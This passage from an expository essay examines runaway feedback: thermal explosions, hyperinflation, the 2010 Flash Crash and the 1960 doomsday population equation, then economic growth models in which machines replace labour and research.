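A vessel can cross the threshold simply by being bigger, because heat production depends on its volume and heat loss on its surface. In Semenov's model, δ is proportional to the vessel's width. The gas in a vessel with δ = 0.30 settles about 7 °C above its surroundings. In a vessel of the same shape but a quarter wider, δ is 0.375 and the same gas explodes. Large heaps of coal or damp hay can catch fire without a spark for the same reason.

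A spark can also ignite fuel that is below the threshold. At δ = 0.30, heating and cooling balance at a second, unstable temperature, θ = 1.78. If a spark heats the gas by more than that (about 25 °C in the example), the temperature runs away; otherwise the gas cools down again.

In reality, the fuel runs out, so θ stays finite. If burning all of it would raise the temperature by 1,400 °C, θ can't exceed about 100. At δ = 1, only a few percent of the fuel has burned when the temperature shoots up, so the explosion comes close to the time that the equation gives. At δ = 0.37, reaching θ = 1 uses at least 1 percent of the fuel. That cuts the heating by 1 percent, as if δ had dropped to 0.366, which is below the threshold, so the gas cools instead of exploding. A scarce input can therefore prevent a marginal runaway, but it only sets the final level of a strong one.

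### Hyperinflation

People who expect prices to rise try to spend their money sooner, which pushes prices up. If the amount of money is fixed, higher prices restrain spending because the same banknotes buy less. This restraint weakens when a government prints money to cover its deficit. According to Sornette, Takayasu and Zhou, in *Finite-Time Singularity Signature of Hyperinflation* (2003), hyperinflation also cuts the real value of taxes between the day the state sets them and the day people pay. This enlarges the deficit and gives the government a reason to print more.

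In his 1956 essay *The Monetary Dynamics of Hyperinflation*, the American economist Phillip Cagan worked out when expectations alone could cause runaway inflation. He multiplied two quantities: how sharply people reduce the money they hold when they expect more inflation, and how quickly they revise their expectations when actual inflation changes. If the product is below 1, people's reactions to an extra point of inflation add less than another point, and the disturbance fades. If the product is above 1, inflation feeds on itself even with a steady money supply. Cagan concluded that in most of the cases he studied, printing money had driven the inflation and expectations had amplified it.

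Hungary's hyperinflation after the Second World War is the most extreme on record. Economists usually estimate that prices doubled about every 15 hours in July 1946. At that rate, a wage paid on Monday morning would lose more than 95 percent of its value by Thursday evening.

Sornette and colleagues asked whether such episodes follow a curve with a singularity. In their model, people barely revise their expectations after small price changes and revise them disproportionately after large ones. The inflation rate r then follows dr/dt = ar^m, with a constant a and m above 1. This is the growth equation, with the inflation rate as the growing quantity instead of the price level. They fitted the resulting curve to Hungarian prices from 30 April 1945 to 15 July 1946 and got a critical date of 3 September 1946. Their fit implies that m = 1.5, and its doubling times shrink as follows:

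| Date in 1946 | Days before the critical date | Doubling time of prices |
|---|---|---|
| 6 April | 150 | 6.6 days |
| 26 May | 100 | 2.9 days |
| 15 July | 50 | 17 hours |

The last row is close to the usual estimate of 15 hours. On the fitted curve, prices rose by a factor of about 3 × 10¹⁸ by 15 July. They kept rising after that, and Cagan estimated that they rose by a factor of about 3.8 × 10²⁷ in total from August 1945 to the end of July 1946. Hungary introduced a new currency, the forint, that summer, several weeks before the critical date.

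The fit to German exchange rates up to 1 November 1923 gives a critical date in December of that year. For both countries, the date hardly changed when the three authors used only the second half of the data. They also reported good fits for Peru and Bolivia, but in the same test those dates shifted by months or years.

The curve failed for Brazil, Israel and Nicaragua, putting their critical dates between 2020 and 2080, decades after their inflations had ended. Sornette and colleagues suggested that prices in these countries had already begun to level off. They then fitted the same formula to the price instead of its logarithm, and admitted that this gave much less predictive power. Changing what is fitted after the first attempt has failed makes a good fit easier to find, so these three countries add little support.

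Even the good fits don't establish a singularity. An earlier study by Mizuno, Takayasu and Takayasu had described the same seven inflations as doubly exponential, which never reaches infinity. Sornette and colleagues accept that the two curves look essentially the same until very close to the critical date, and that a true singularity is impossible if prices change in steps, as it is in any loop with a minimum generation time. Their equation also has no damping, so taken literally it would eventually turn even mild inflation into hyperinflation. It is better at describing a runaway that has already started than at explaining why most countries never have one.

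Whether hyperinflation looks like a singularity also depends on what is measured. As the value of the pengő, the old currency, falls toward zero, prices in pengő rise toward infinity, but a worthless currency is less mysterious than an infinite price. Reform worked by replacing the pengő with a currency in which people didn't yet expect prices to rise. The new currency would have achieved little if the government had kept printing money at the old rate.

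### The Flash Crash

The most precisely timed of these runaways, the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, lasted 36 minutes. US share prices were already down more than 4 percent on the day that afternoon, then fell another 5 to 6 percent within minutes before recovering almost as fast. The main official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC and the SEC, which regulate US futures and shares respectively.

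The 2010 Flash Crash began with a fund that wanted to protect itself against falling share prices. The fund set a computer program to sell 75,000 E-minis, which are futures contracts that follow the S&P 500 share index. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers. They soon sold the contracts on, often to one another. This trading raised the volume, which made the program sell faster. The program sold at 9 percent of volume, so this loop alone would make its sales grow from minute to minute only if each contract it sold led to more than 11 contracts of trading (1 divided by 0.09).

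A second loop involved potential buyers. *Heterogenous criticality in high frequency finance* (2021), summarising the regulators' findings, reports that the sudden fall triggered most participants' risk limits and their systems stopped trading. Some high-frequency firms continued until they reached their own limits on losses or holdings, then sold too. Low prices normally attract buyers, which damps a fall, but that afternoon falling prices drove buyers away, so each further sale moved the price more.

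The timings below come from the regulators' report, as quoted in *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010), and from a trade-press summary, FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

| Time (New York, p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund's program starts selling. |
| About 2:45 | High-frequency firms trade 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds. |
| 2:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders remain, under 1 percent of the morning's level. The exchange pauses trading. |
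| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and prices stabilise. |
| 2:51 | The fund's program stops selling. |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its price before the fall. |

When trading paused, the E-mini had fallen 5.1 percent in 13 minutes. The remaining buy orders in this market, one of the world's busiest, were worth less than $60 million. Over the next 23 minutes the price rose 6.4 percent.

An automatic system at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which runs the E-mini market, paused trading because the next orders threatened to set off a cascade. The Institute for Financial Markets explains that traders could enter, change and cancel orders during those five seconds, but no trades could go through. This gave buyers time to return without having to trade at whatever price came next. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credited the pause with making the recovery possible. It had an interest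 in saying so, but the timing supports the claim, since the price reached its low for the day just as the pause began.

The fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause, and it kept selling heavily for more than five minutes afterwards while the price rose. There were more willing buyers during the recovery than during the crash, so the program's size alone can't explain the crash.

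Researchers still disagree about the cause. Kirilenko and colleagues, whose early analysis partly informed the official account, conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last available contracts at each price ahead of slower traders. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, a 2012 paper, reviews several rival explanations. In one, by Cespa and Foucault, prices become less informative when fewer people trade, and less informative prices drive more traders away. In another, Biais, Foucault and Moinas blame the advantage that fast traders have over slow ones, who always risk trading with someone better informed.

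*Rock around the Clock* (2014) reports a simulation that supports a larger role for speed. The simulated market had flash crashes, defined as falls of at least 5 percent with a recovery within 30 minutes, only when high-frequency traders took part. But the result depends on the trading rules that the programmers gave the fast traders. Another possible cause is spoofing, which means placing large orders with the intention of cancelling them. In April 2015, the US Department of Justice charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader, with fraud and manipulation, including spoofing just before the 2010 crash.

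The five-second pause in E-mini trading did not stop the rest of the market. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds went through at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels. Many were sales for small investors who had standing orders to sell if the price fell below a set level. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee later said the pause had worked well but warned that five seconds might be too short if major news broke. New rules after 2010 did not prevent another flash crash on 24 August 2015, according to Encyclopedia.pub.

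### How runaways end

All four runaways ended at a finite level, as any physical process must, but the levels varied enormously. The E-mini fell by 5 percent, while Hungarian prices rose by a factor of nearly 4 × 10²⁷. The E-mini already had an automatic safeguard, whereas Hungary's government had to give up its currency to end a runaway that lasted about a year. A fire is limited by its supply of fuel. Chernobyl's reactor had no safeguard that worked in the state it was in, and the surge stopped only when it had wrecked the core.

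Only the E-mini's price returned to roughly where it had started. The fuel was permanently consumed, the pengő never recovered, and nobody could restart the reactor. The market was stable against that afternoon's shock with its automatic pause, but might not have been without it.

In each case, people or accidents pushed the system past a threshold that was hard to detect from inside. The Chernobyl staff could not easily read their margin, and a vessel of gas at δ = 0.37 looks much like one at 0.36 until it explodes.

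These cases don't show how common runaways are, because this section includes only systems that ran away. A fair sample would also include reactors that ran quietly for decades, heaps of hay that only got warm, and countries whose inflation rose and fell again. Collecting more runaways doesn't solve this problem. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* mentions a set of 18,520 very small flash crashes, and *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes* (2017) reports that such crashes usually hit one share at a time. The set shows that small runaways are far more frequent than the 2010 Flash Crash suggests, but estimating how often a disturbance becomes a runaway would also require a count of the price falls that died away.

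The Flash Crash is the only one of the four in which automation made up much of the feedback loop, and the market came within seconds of running out of buyers before most people could have reacted. The trading programs sped up the selling, but they were no better at trading at 2:45 than at 2:32. The crash is therefore evidence about fast automated reactions rather than about machines that make better machines.

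## The long record of population and output

Human population growth resembles machines making better machines more closely than any of those four runaways do. For thousands of years, people invented better ways to produce food, and the extra food supported more people, some of whom made further inventions. In 1960, three researchers at the University of Illinois fitted this growth with an equation that had a singularity on 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed.

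### The 1960 forecast

Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply more slowly as the bottle fills up, because they compete for food. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, suggested that the opposite might hold for creatures that can communicate. People form coalitions against hunger and disease, and a larger coalition may be more effective, so the growth rate could rise with the population. They wrote this as

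dN/dt = aN^(1 + 1/k)

where N is the population and a and k are positive constants. The growth exponent is 1 + 1/k, which is always above 1, so the equation always has a singularity.

To find the constants, they collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, leaving out any that seemed to copy another. The best fit was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.990

where t is the year. The fitted k of 0.990 makes the growth exponent 2.01, and each doubling takes about half of the time left before the singularity. The estimates typically differed from the curve by 7 percent. The margin of error on the date was 5.5 years either way, so the fit could not single out a day. The thirteenth of November was von Foerster's birthday, as Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) points out.

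Here is what the formula gives for later dates, next to the actual population:

| Date | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1974 | 3.5 billion | 4.0 billion |
| 1994 | 5.6 billion | 5.7 billion |
| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 7.0 billion |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.9 billion |
| 13 October 2026 | about 2,000 billion | 8.3 billion |

(The last actual figure comes from DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, an article that appeared exactly a month before the date.)

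The forecast did well for about thirty years. In an October 2026 essay in *Science*, reported by Nautilus, the economist Javier Birchenall found that curves of this kind beat the conventional projections of the 1960s and 1970s, which were repeatedly too low. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) dates the population's fall behind the forecast to around 1993, while Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, has the population still ahead in 1994. Population and forecast were so close in those years that the crossover date depends on which population estimate is used.

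The growth rate had diverged from the formula much earlier. The formula gives a growth rate of 0.99 divided by the number of years left, which is 1.5 percent in 1960 and 2.1 percent in 1980. The actual rate peaked at just over 2 percent in the 1960s and fell to about 1.8 percent by 1980. The population stayed above the formula's figure for so long only because it was already ahead when growth began to slow. Anyone who compared only the totals would have thought the equation sound for more than two decades after the growth rate stopped rising.

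It is unclear how seriously von Foerster meant the forecast. Rocha (2026), who had discussed the paper with him, calls it tongue-in-cheek in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* and thinks its purpose was to get people to act. According to MacEachern's *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, von Foerster had trained as a magician and never broke character in public. He once sent *Science* a withering reply to a letter about the paper, then had to rewrite it hurriedly when he learned the letter was a joke. The equation fitted the record regardless of his intentions, so they don't affect the test.

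### How more people led to more people

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer gave the loop an economic mechanism based on two assumptions. The first, from Thomas Malthus in 1798, is that population grows until income per head is back at subsistence, so better technology ends up supporting more people instead of richer ones. The second is that everybody has the same small chance of a useful idea, and that one person's idea can serve everyone. Under these assumptions, technology improves at a percentage rate proportional to the number of people.

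Suppose that a population P with technology A produces A × P^α on a fixed amount of land, where α is between 0 and 1 because extra workers on the same land add less and less. Output per head is A / P^(1−α). If this always returns to subsistence, P must be proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). With α = ½, for instance, technology that is twice as good supports four times as many people. The population's percentage growth rate is therefore a fixed multiple of technology's, which is itself proportional to P. The result is

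dP/dt = cP²

with c a constant. The growth exponent is 2, almost exactly what the 1960 fit had found without any economics.

Kremer also tested the idea without relying on estimates of the ancient world's total population. When the ice sheets melted about 12,000 years ago, rising seas cut the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island off from the Old World and from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced faster. By 1500, the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. This order matches the prediction, but there are only five regions, and they also differed in which plants and animals people could domesticate.

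The assumption about ideas is rough. Sergey Tsirel, who has modelled population growth himself, objects that most inventions came from small areas in special periods, such as ancient Greece and Renaissance Italy, while huge regions invented very little. Kremer's equation needs only a steady average over long periods, but the objection is a good reason not to trust the equation over a century or two.

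### Why the acceleration stopped

The Malthusian assumption failed first. In the industrial countries, output began to grow faster than population could, so incomes rose well above subsistence, and richer parents then had fewer children.

In what demographers call the demographic transition, death rates fall first, thanks to clean water, vaccines and better food. Families stay large, so the population grows very fast for some decades. Then birth rates fall too, because parents no longer need six children to be confident that two will survive, schooling makes each child more expensive, and women gain access to paid work and contraception. The world average fell from about 5 births per woman in the early 1960s to a little over 2 today. The very fast growth of the mid-twentieth century, which looked like the approach to a singularity, came partly from the first stage of this transition.

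Von Foerster and colleagues had described the missing damping themselves, as a policy rather than as a term in their equation. They wanted a "peoplo-stat", a thermostat for population, which would have to cut the birth rate to about half its 1960 level and the average family to just over two children. They expected this to be extraordinarily difficult. According to SciTechDaily, the global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. Some governments pushed for smaller families, and China enforced limits harshly, but births also fell in many countries that had no such policy.

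The population still grows by a little under 1 percent a year, because death rates have fallen as well and many countries have large numbers of young adults. UN projections reported in Correio do Estado's *Cientistas fazem previsão assustadora sobre o fim do mundo* (2026) show it peaking near 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and falling to about 10.2 billion by 2100. These projections have been coming down. In 2019 the UN expected a peak of 10.9 billion just before 2100 (Muir, 2024, *Occasional Paper*).

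Biology would have prevented the singularity even if parents had gone on wanting large families. From 2002 onwards the formula requires growth of more than 4 percent a year, which is about as fast as any country has grown through births alone. A child also needs fifteen years or more to become a parent or an inventor, which limits how short the loop's generation time can be. If fertility had not fallen and the population had grown at that biological limit, growth would have been exponential and the population would have stayed finite. It would be about 20 billion today, more than 11 billion above the actual figure.

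### Fits to the world economy

Output can keep accelerating after population stops doing so, so later researchers looked at both. In a 2001 paper, Johansen and Sornette fitted curves with a singularity to world population, world output and share indices. Some of the curves included oscillations that quicken as the singularity approaches. They found a common date for the singularity of 2052, give or take ten years.

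They knew that population growth had already peaked, in 1970 by their figures. They attributed this to friction and the finite size of the system, and concluded that the world had entered the transition to a new regime. This reading is hard to disprove, because acceleration can be taken as the approach to the critical date and a slowdown as the start of the transition.

The economist David Roodman published a more careful fit in 2020, using estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. In his model, output at each moment grows by an expected amount plus a random shock, and later growth starts from the resulting level. Shocks can therefore have lasting effects, as when a plague kills a third of the population and lowers output for generations. An ordinary curve fit treats each gap between the data and the curve as a separate error, as if the economy had returned to the curve by the next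 observation. Running Roodman's model forward many times produces a range of possible dates for a singularity, with a median of 2047.

Roodman took the result as a sign that the world economy is not stable over the long run. When he added natural resources to the model, it could collapse as well as explode.

Recent growth fits such dates badly. If we ignore the shocks, the formula for the blow-up date gives the growth rate required today as 1/((p − 1)T), where p is the growth exponent and T is the number of years left. With 21 years left until 2047, that is nearly 5 percent a year for an exponent of 2, and nearly 10 percent for an exponent of 1.5. World output has lately grown by about 3 percent a year, down from about 5 percent in the 1960s, so a singularity in 2047 would require growth to speed up sharply.

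### One curve or a few jumps

In 2000 Robin Hanson, another economist, described the same history differently. He fitted two million years of world output with three periods of exponential growth, which he called hunting, farming and industry. Output grew about a hundred times faster in each period than in the one before, and multiplied by a few hundred before the next began.

Over the long run, this staircase looks like a smooth acceleration. Suppose output rises 300-fold from one period to the next while the growth rate rises 100-fold. On average, the growth rate then rises as output to the power 0.81 (the logarithm of 100 divided by the logarithm of 300). A smooth curve with a growth exponent of 1.81 has the same average slope. With only a few uncertain data points in each period, a statistical fit could easily fail to distinguish the two.

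Between jumps, the growth rate stays flat in Hanson's account, whereas on a smooth curve it keeps rising. The steady 2 percent growth of US income per head over 150 years and the lack of acceleration in world output since the 1960s both fit Hanson's account better, but neither rules out another jump. Hanson thought his pattern weakly suggested that a new period, with output doubling in days, might begin within the next century. His three periods contain only two jumps, which is very little to extrapolate from.

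In an earlier essay, Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, had reached a later date by a different route. He divided the growth rate of total consumption by the rate of return that investors demand, which he took to be 3 percent plus the growth rate of consumption per head. If x is this ratio, n is population growth and g is growth per head, both in percent, then

g = (3x − n) / (1 − x)

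As x approaches 1, growth per head goes to infinity, provided n stays below 3. Hanson estimated x at 13 percent in 1750, 34 percent in 1825, 50 percent in 1905 and 68 percent in 1995. If x kept rising at the same pace, it would reach 100 percent in about a century and a half.

Part of that rise came from population growth, which Hanson put at 0.4 percent a year in 1750 and 1.4 percent in 1995. Falling fertility has since reduced population growth to about 0.9 percent. If consumption per head still grows by 2 percent, x has fallen to 2.9/5, or 58 percent, and the world is further from Hanson's fast mode than when he wrote.

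### The quality of the ancient figures

All of these fits depend on figures for periods when hardly anybody counted people, let alone output. For much of the ancient world, researchers multiply the inhabited area by a guess at its population density. To get output, they often multiply that population by an income per person close to subsistence. An output series made this way already assumes, as Malthus did, that income stays near subsistence, so its agreement with a Malthusian model is not evidence for that model.

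Estimates collected by the US Census Bureau for AD 1 range from 170 to 400 million people, while the 1960 formula gives 95 million. The same collection has 254 to 345 million for AD 1000, so the population may have barely grown in a thousand years during which the formula has it nearly doubling. Birchenall adds that somebody in 200 BC who extended the trend since the start of farming would have expected today's population by the year 1000. As Von Foerster and colleagues pointed out, the formula also puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, which is many times the age of the universe.

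In 2020 the researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that the data are too poor to distinguish a smooth acceleration from a few separate jumps. Defenders of the smooth curve can reply that the acceleration itself is not in doubt. Most estimates put the population in 10,000 BC between 1 and 10 million, which implies average growth of between 0.03 and 0.06 percent a year over the next ten thousand years, compared with about 1.3 percent in the twentieth century. Even allowing for plausible errors in the ancient figures, the growth rate rose at least twentyfold.

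They can also point to Roodman's random shocks, which allow for both a stagnant millennium and a sudden Industrial Revolution under the same law. But a model that allows so much to chance is hard to contradict with a single history. The twentyfold rise is good evidence that growth has sped up enormously, which counts against the view that the world economy always returns to one fixed growth rate. It doesn't settle whether any single law, with or without a singularity, describes growth from 10,000 BC to the present.

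### Machines in place of people

The population forecast supports the claim that damping usually stops a runaway. Its equation fitted two thousand years of estimates, but a force it omitted began to take effect about sixty years before the critical date, when there were only about 3 billion people. The support is limited, because this is one case and population growth had been accelerating for a very long time before anything restrained it. Nobody could have derived the damping from general principles about stable systems, because it came from parents choosing to have fewer children as they grew richer.

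A firm can build more machines out of its output as soon as that is profitable, without waiting the fifteen years a child takes to grow up. Firms also buy more machines when returns rise, whereas people had fewer children as their incomes rose. If machines could also do research, more output would again pay for more researchers, as it did in Kremer's Malthusian world, restoring the link between the two that falling fertility broke.

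"1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled", an essay read out on SSC Podcast (2019), makes this argument. Its author calls it very speculative and credits most of its good ideas to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. The restored loop would still need machines that can replace people in nearly all production and invention, because any essential task left to people would again tie growth to a population that has almost stopped growing.

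## Growth models in which machines replace labour

Whether machines could restore that loop depends on how an economy turns output into machines and machines into ideas. Economists have written both steps as equations, starting from a model of stable growth.

### Why the standard model returns to its path

In 1956 the American economist Robert Solow described an economy in which people save a fixed share of output and use it to build machines. A farm with ten workers and one tractor gains a lot from a second tractor and almost nothing from an eleventh. Each extra machine adds less output than the one before but still wears out, so the stock of machines settles at the level that savings can maintain.

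Let k be capital (machines, buildings and other equipment) per worker, adjusted for the level of technology. Then

dk/dt = sk^α − (n + g + δ)k

Here s is the share of output saved, n is the growth rate of the workforce, g is the growth rate of output per worker on the steady path, and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. The exponent α is capital's share of income, about 0.3 today. The first term is new investment, and the second is the investment needed to keep k constant.

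Writing z for k^(1−α) simplifies the equation to dz/dt = (1−α)(s − (n+g+δ)z). Any gap between z and its resting value therefore shrinks at a rate of (1−α)(n+g+δ) a year, which is 5.6 percent if α is 0.3 and n+g+δ is 8 percent. If a war destroys half the machines, output at first drops 19 percent below its path. After about 12 years, half the gap in z has closed and output is 9 percent below its path.

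The recovery depends heavily on α:

| Capital's share α | Output just after losing half the machines | Time to close half the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 81% of its path | 12 years |
| 0.6 | 66% | 22 years |
| 0.9 | 54% | 87 years |
| 1 | 50% | never |

In the last row, machines produce everything without workers, so the returns to adding machines don't diminish. An economy that loses half its machines stays half the size it would have been, with no tendency to return to its earlier path or to enter runaway growth.

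### What automation does to capital's share

In a model that the economist Joseph Zeira published in 1998, production consists of many tasks, and α is the share of them that machines do. Aghion and colleagues use it as their starting point. Its long-run growth per head is the rate at which technology improves, divided by 1 − α. If technology improves by 1.4 percent a year, growth is 2 percent at α = 0.3 and 14 percent at α = 0.9, because more of each gain in output goes into machines that produce further gains. (Faster growth also raises g in the recovery formula, so with α at 0.9 half the gap would close in about 35 years instead of 87.)

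This model fits history poorly, because people have been automating tasks for 200 years, while growth and capital's share of income stayed fairly constant for most of the twentieth century. Aghion and colleagues explain this by treating tasks as weak links. When machines take over some tasks, people concentrate on the remaining ones, which limit output. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is ½ and firms automate 1 percent of the remaining tasks every year, long-run growth is a steady 2 percent. Growth stays at that rate even as the automated share of tasks approaches 100 percent, as long as some tasks always remain for people.

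Automating the last task changes this. Output is then AK, where A is what a unit of capital produces in a year, and capital grows at the rate sA − δ. Suppose a machine produces a third of its own value each year (A), owners reinvest a quarter of that output (s), and 5 percent of machines wear out annually (δ). The stock of machines then grows by 3.3 percent a year. If better technology doubles A, the rate rises to 11.7 percent, and a second doubling raises it to 28 percent. If technology improves by 2 percent a year, each doubling takes 35 years. Aghion and colleagues call this a Type I explosion, not a singularity.

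The economy could reach α = 1 without any new invention. Trammell and Korinek describe robots that can do any job but are at first too expensive to be worth building. As capital accumulates and wages rise, the robots become profitable. If α starts at ⅓, this happens when capital per worker exceeds half the price of a robot that replaces one worker. Until then the economy recovers from shocks as it does in Solow's model, so no one could predict the change from the economy's past behaviour.

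### When machines also produce ideas

So far technology has improved at a rate set from outside. Now let output build capital and let capital produce ideas:

dK/dt = A^a K^α

dA/dt = K^b A^φ

K is capital and A is technology. The exponent a measures how strongly technology raises output, and b measures how strongly capital raises the output of research. Existing ideas make new ones easier to find if φ is positive and harder to find if it is negative. We hold the population constant and ignore depreciation for now.

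To find out whether these equations blow up, divide the first by the second and collect the K terms on one side:

K^(b−α) dK = A^(a−φ) dA

Adding up the small steps on each side shows that, once both quantities are large, K^(b+1−α) is proportional to A^(a+1−φ). K is therefore proportional to a power of A, and substituting it into the second equation leaves the familiar growth equation, dA/dt = constant × A^p, with

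p = φ + b(a + 1 − φ) / (b + 1 − α)

There is a singularity if p is above 1, which simplifies to

ab > (1 − α)(1 − φ)

The left side measures the strength of the two links, from technology to capital and from capital to technology, and the right side measures the diminishing returns that weaken each round of the loop. Wear and tear grows only in proportion to K, so it can delay the blow-up but doesn't change the condition.

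Aghion and colleagues published this condition, but Charles Jones has since marked the last step of their printed proof as wrong and credited Philip Trammell with a correct one. Jones's *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (2026) also presents a proof that a language model wrote at his prompting. This proof replaces K with K^(1−α) and A with A^(1−φ), which simplifies both equations as z simplified Solow's, and reaches the same condition.

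Suppose α, b and φ are all ½, so that machines do half of the tasks in production and half of those in research. The right side is then ¼ and the left side is a/2, so these equations produce a singularity without full automation if a is greater than ½.

The blow-up may still be far off. With these values, p = ¾ + a/2. If technology is growing by 2 percent a year and capital has settled into its long-run relation to technology, the blow-up comes after 1,000 years when a = 0.6 and after 200 years when a = 1.

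The value of φ in this example is also generous. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that φ is about −2 for the economy as a whole, meaning that ideas have become much harder to find. With that value, a = 1, and machines doing the same share of tasks in production and research, the share must exceed three-quarters to cross the threshold. At a share of one-third, the left side is ⅓ and the right side is 2, so an economy like today's would be far from the threshold.

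### Automating production, research or both

The same condition covers most of the cases in Trammell and Korinek's review. If machines do all the research but people remain the bottleneck in production, output is proportional to A times the number of workers, so α = 0, a = 1 and the condition becomes b > 1 − φ. In the usual notation, b is λ, the response of research to effort, and 1 − φ is β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find. A singularity therefore requires the returns ratio r = λ/β to exceed 1. Bloom and colleagues' estimate of r for the whole economy is about ⅓, although estimates for chips and software are higher.

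If r is ⅓, automating research would still raise long-run technological growth in the review's model, from a third of the population's growth rate to a half. Technology could also grow much faster for a time. Trammell and Korinek calculate that the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers, if software were as capable and efficient as a human brain. But a permanent tenfold increase in research effort would, by itself, eventually raise technology to only about 2.2 times (the cube root of 10) the level it would otherwise have reached.

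Automating production as well has a much larger effect. Once α = 1, the right side of the condition is zero, so any contribution from capital to research satisfies it. The growth exponent is then 1 + a, whatever the value of φ. Machines that build machines already multiply exponentially, and so does the research they can do. Even if ideas are very hard to find, each one makes the machines multiply faster.

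The review's main cases look like this, with "singularity" meaning a Type II explosion:

| Machines replace people in | Further assumption | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Technology improves steadily | Rate rises without limit (Type I) |
| Production | Natural resources take a small, constant share of income | Steady but much faster |
| Research | r below 1, population growing | Steady but faster |
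| Research | r above 1 | Singularity |
| Research | Adding researchers soon stops speeding up research | Steady but faster |
| Research | Each invention earns money only until the next replaces it | Faster or slower |
| Both | Research responds more than very weakly to capital | Singularity |

Natural resources weaken the result but may not overturn it. Trammell and Korinek put the natural resource share of income below 5 percent, so full automation could raise α to about 0.95. With φ at −2 and a at 1, b must then be above 0.15, instead of just above zero, for the result to hold. If technology improves at a steady rate set outside the model, the same 5 percent share replaces the Type I explosion with constant growth at 20 times the rate of technological improvement. Using a model with land, Hanson had earlier calculated that growth would jump from 4.3 to 45 percent a year once robots became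 cheap enough.

The constant share of income going to land and energy is an assumption. If nothing can easily replace them, their share rises as everything else becomes abundant. With b and a both at 1 and φ at −2, growth accelerates until that share reaches one-third. Then the inequality reverses and growth eventually slows.

Automating research may slow growth through a kind of economic damping. An inventor who expects to be overtaken next week has much less reason to invest than one who expects to be overtaken in ten years. Aghion and colleagues model inventions that need one step by machines and another by people. As AI speeds up the first step, each invention stays profitable for less time, so firms spend less on the second. In the limit where inventions follow each other with no gap, that spending falls to zero and growth tapers off. The result depends on research still needing people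 and on firms funding it for profit, though a government could fund the second step instead.

### Automation that learns from use

Most of these models take the pace of automation as given. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) makes it depend on how much the economy produces. In the model, either people or machines can do each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. Every unit of output yields a unit of data about the task, and the productivity of machines at that task is proportional to D^η, where D is the accumulated data and η is between 0 and 1. More data makes machines cheaper to use, so firms use them for more tasks.

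If the amount of capital is fixed, this loop slows down. Machines eventually take over nearly every task, provided that the tasks can't replace one another too easily, but the share left to people falls only as a power of time. With η = 0.2, which Farboodi and colleagues use in an illustration, the share halves each time the time since the start grows 16-fold. If people do 5 percent of the tasks in year 100, they still do 2.5 percent in year 1,600.

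If output can also build capital, the model has a finite-time singularity, even when data has steeply diminishing returns and machines wear out quickly. In a simplified version where machines do nearly everything, output is roughly D^η × K and adds to both capital and data. With D in place of A, the two-equation condition has α = 1, b = 1 and a = φ = η, so it holds for any η above zero. The growth exponent is 1 + η. With η at 0.2 and data initially growing by 3 percent a year, the simplified equations reach a singularity after 167 years.

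This result depends on several assumptions. Farboodi and colleagues treat all tasks as alike in this part of the model, a simplification they consider unimportant to the explosion itself. They also assume that data never loses its value and that every firm can use it free of charge, whereas real companies often keep their data to themselves. The most important assumption is that machines become more productive without limit as data accumulates.

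The reason for this last assumption is that AI systems make fewer errors when they train on more data. Farboodi and colleagues treat productivity as the reciprocal of the error, possibly raised to some power, and themselves call this a substantial assumption. In the simplest version, cutting errors from 1 percent to 0.1 percent makes a machine ten times as productive. That may be reasonable for a self-driving car, which needs a human supervisor until its errors are very rare. It is less plausible for a machine that packs boxes, since raising the share packed correctly from 99 to 99.9 percent hardly changes its output. As with Ord's perfectly reliable machine, the infinity may come from the choice of measure. If productivity had a ceiling, growth in a fully automated economy would settle at a constant rate.

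### Nordhaus's tests

An economy approaching a singularity gradually should show signs of it in ordinary statistics. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity*, looked for them in US data. The cost of a standard computation had fallen by an average of 53 percent a year between 1940 and 2014, and he asked why this had not transformed growth. He answered that people cannot eat electronic output, and that production also needs labour, energy and materials. Fast progress in computing raises growth dramatically only if computing can easily replace other goods and inputs.

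Suppose people buy only information, whose producers become 20 percent more efficient each year, and handicrafts, whose producers improve by 1 percent. If the two are poor substitutes, people spend a growing share of their income on handicrafts as information gets cheaper, and consumption growth falls towards 1 percent. If they are good substitutes, spending shifts to information and growth rises towards 20 percent. Growth could never exceed the faster sector's rate, so neither case would produce a singularity.

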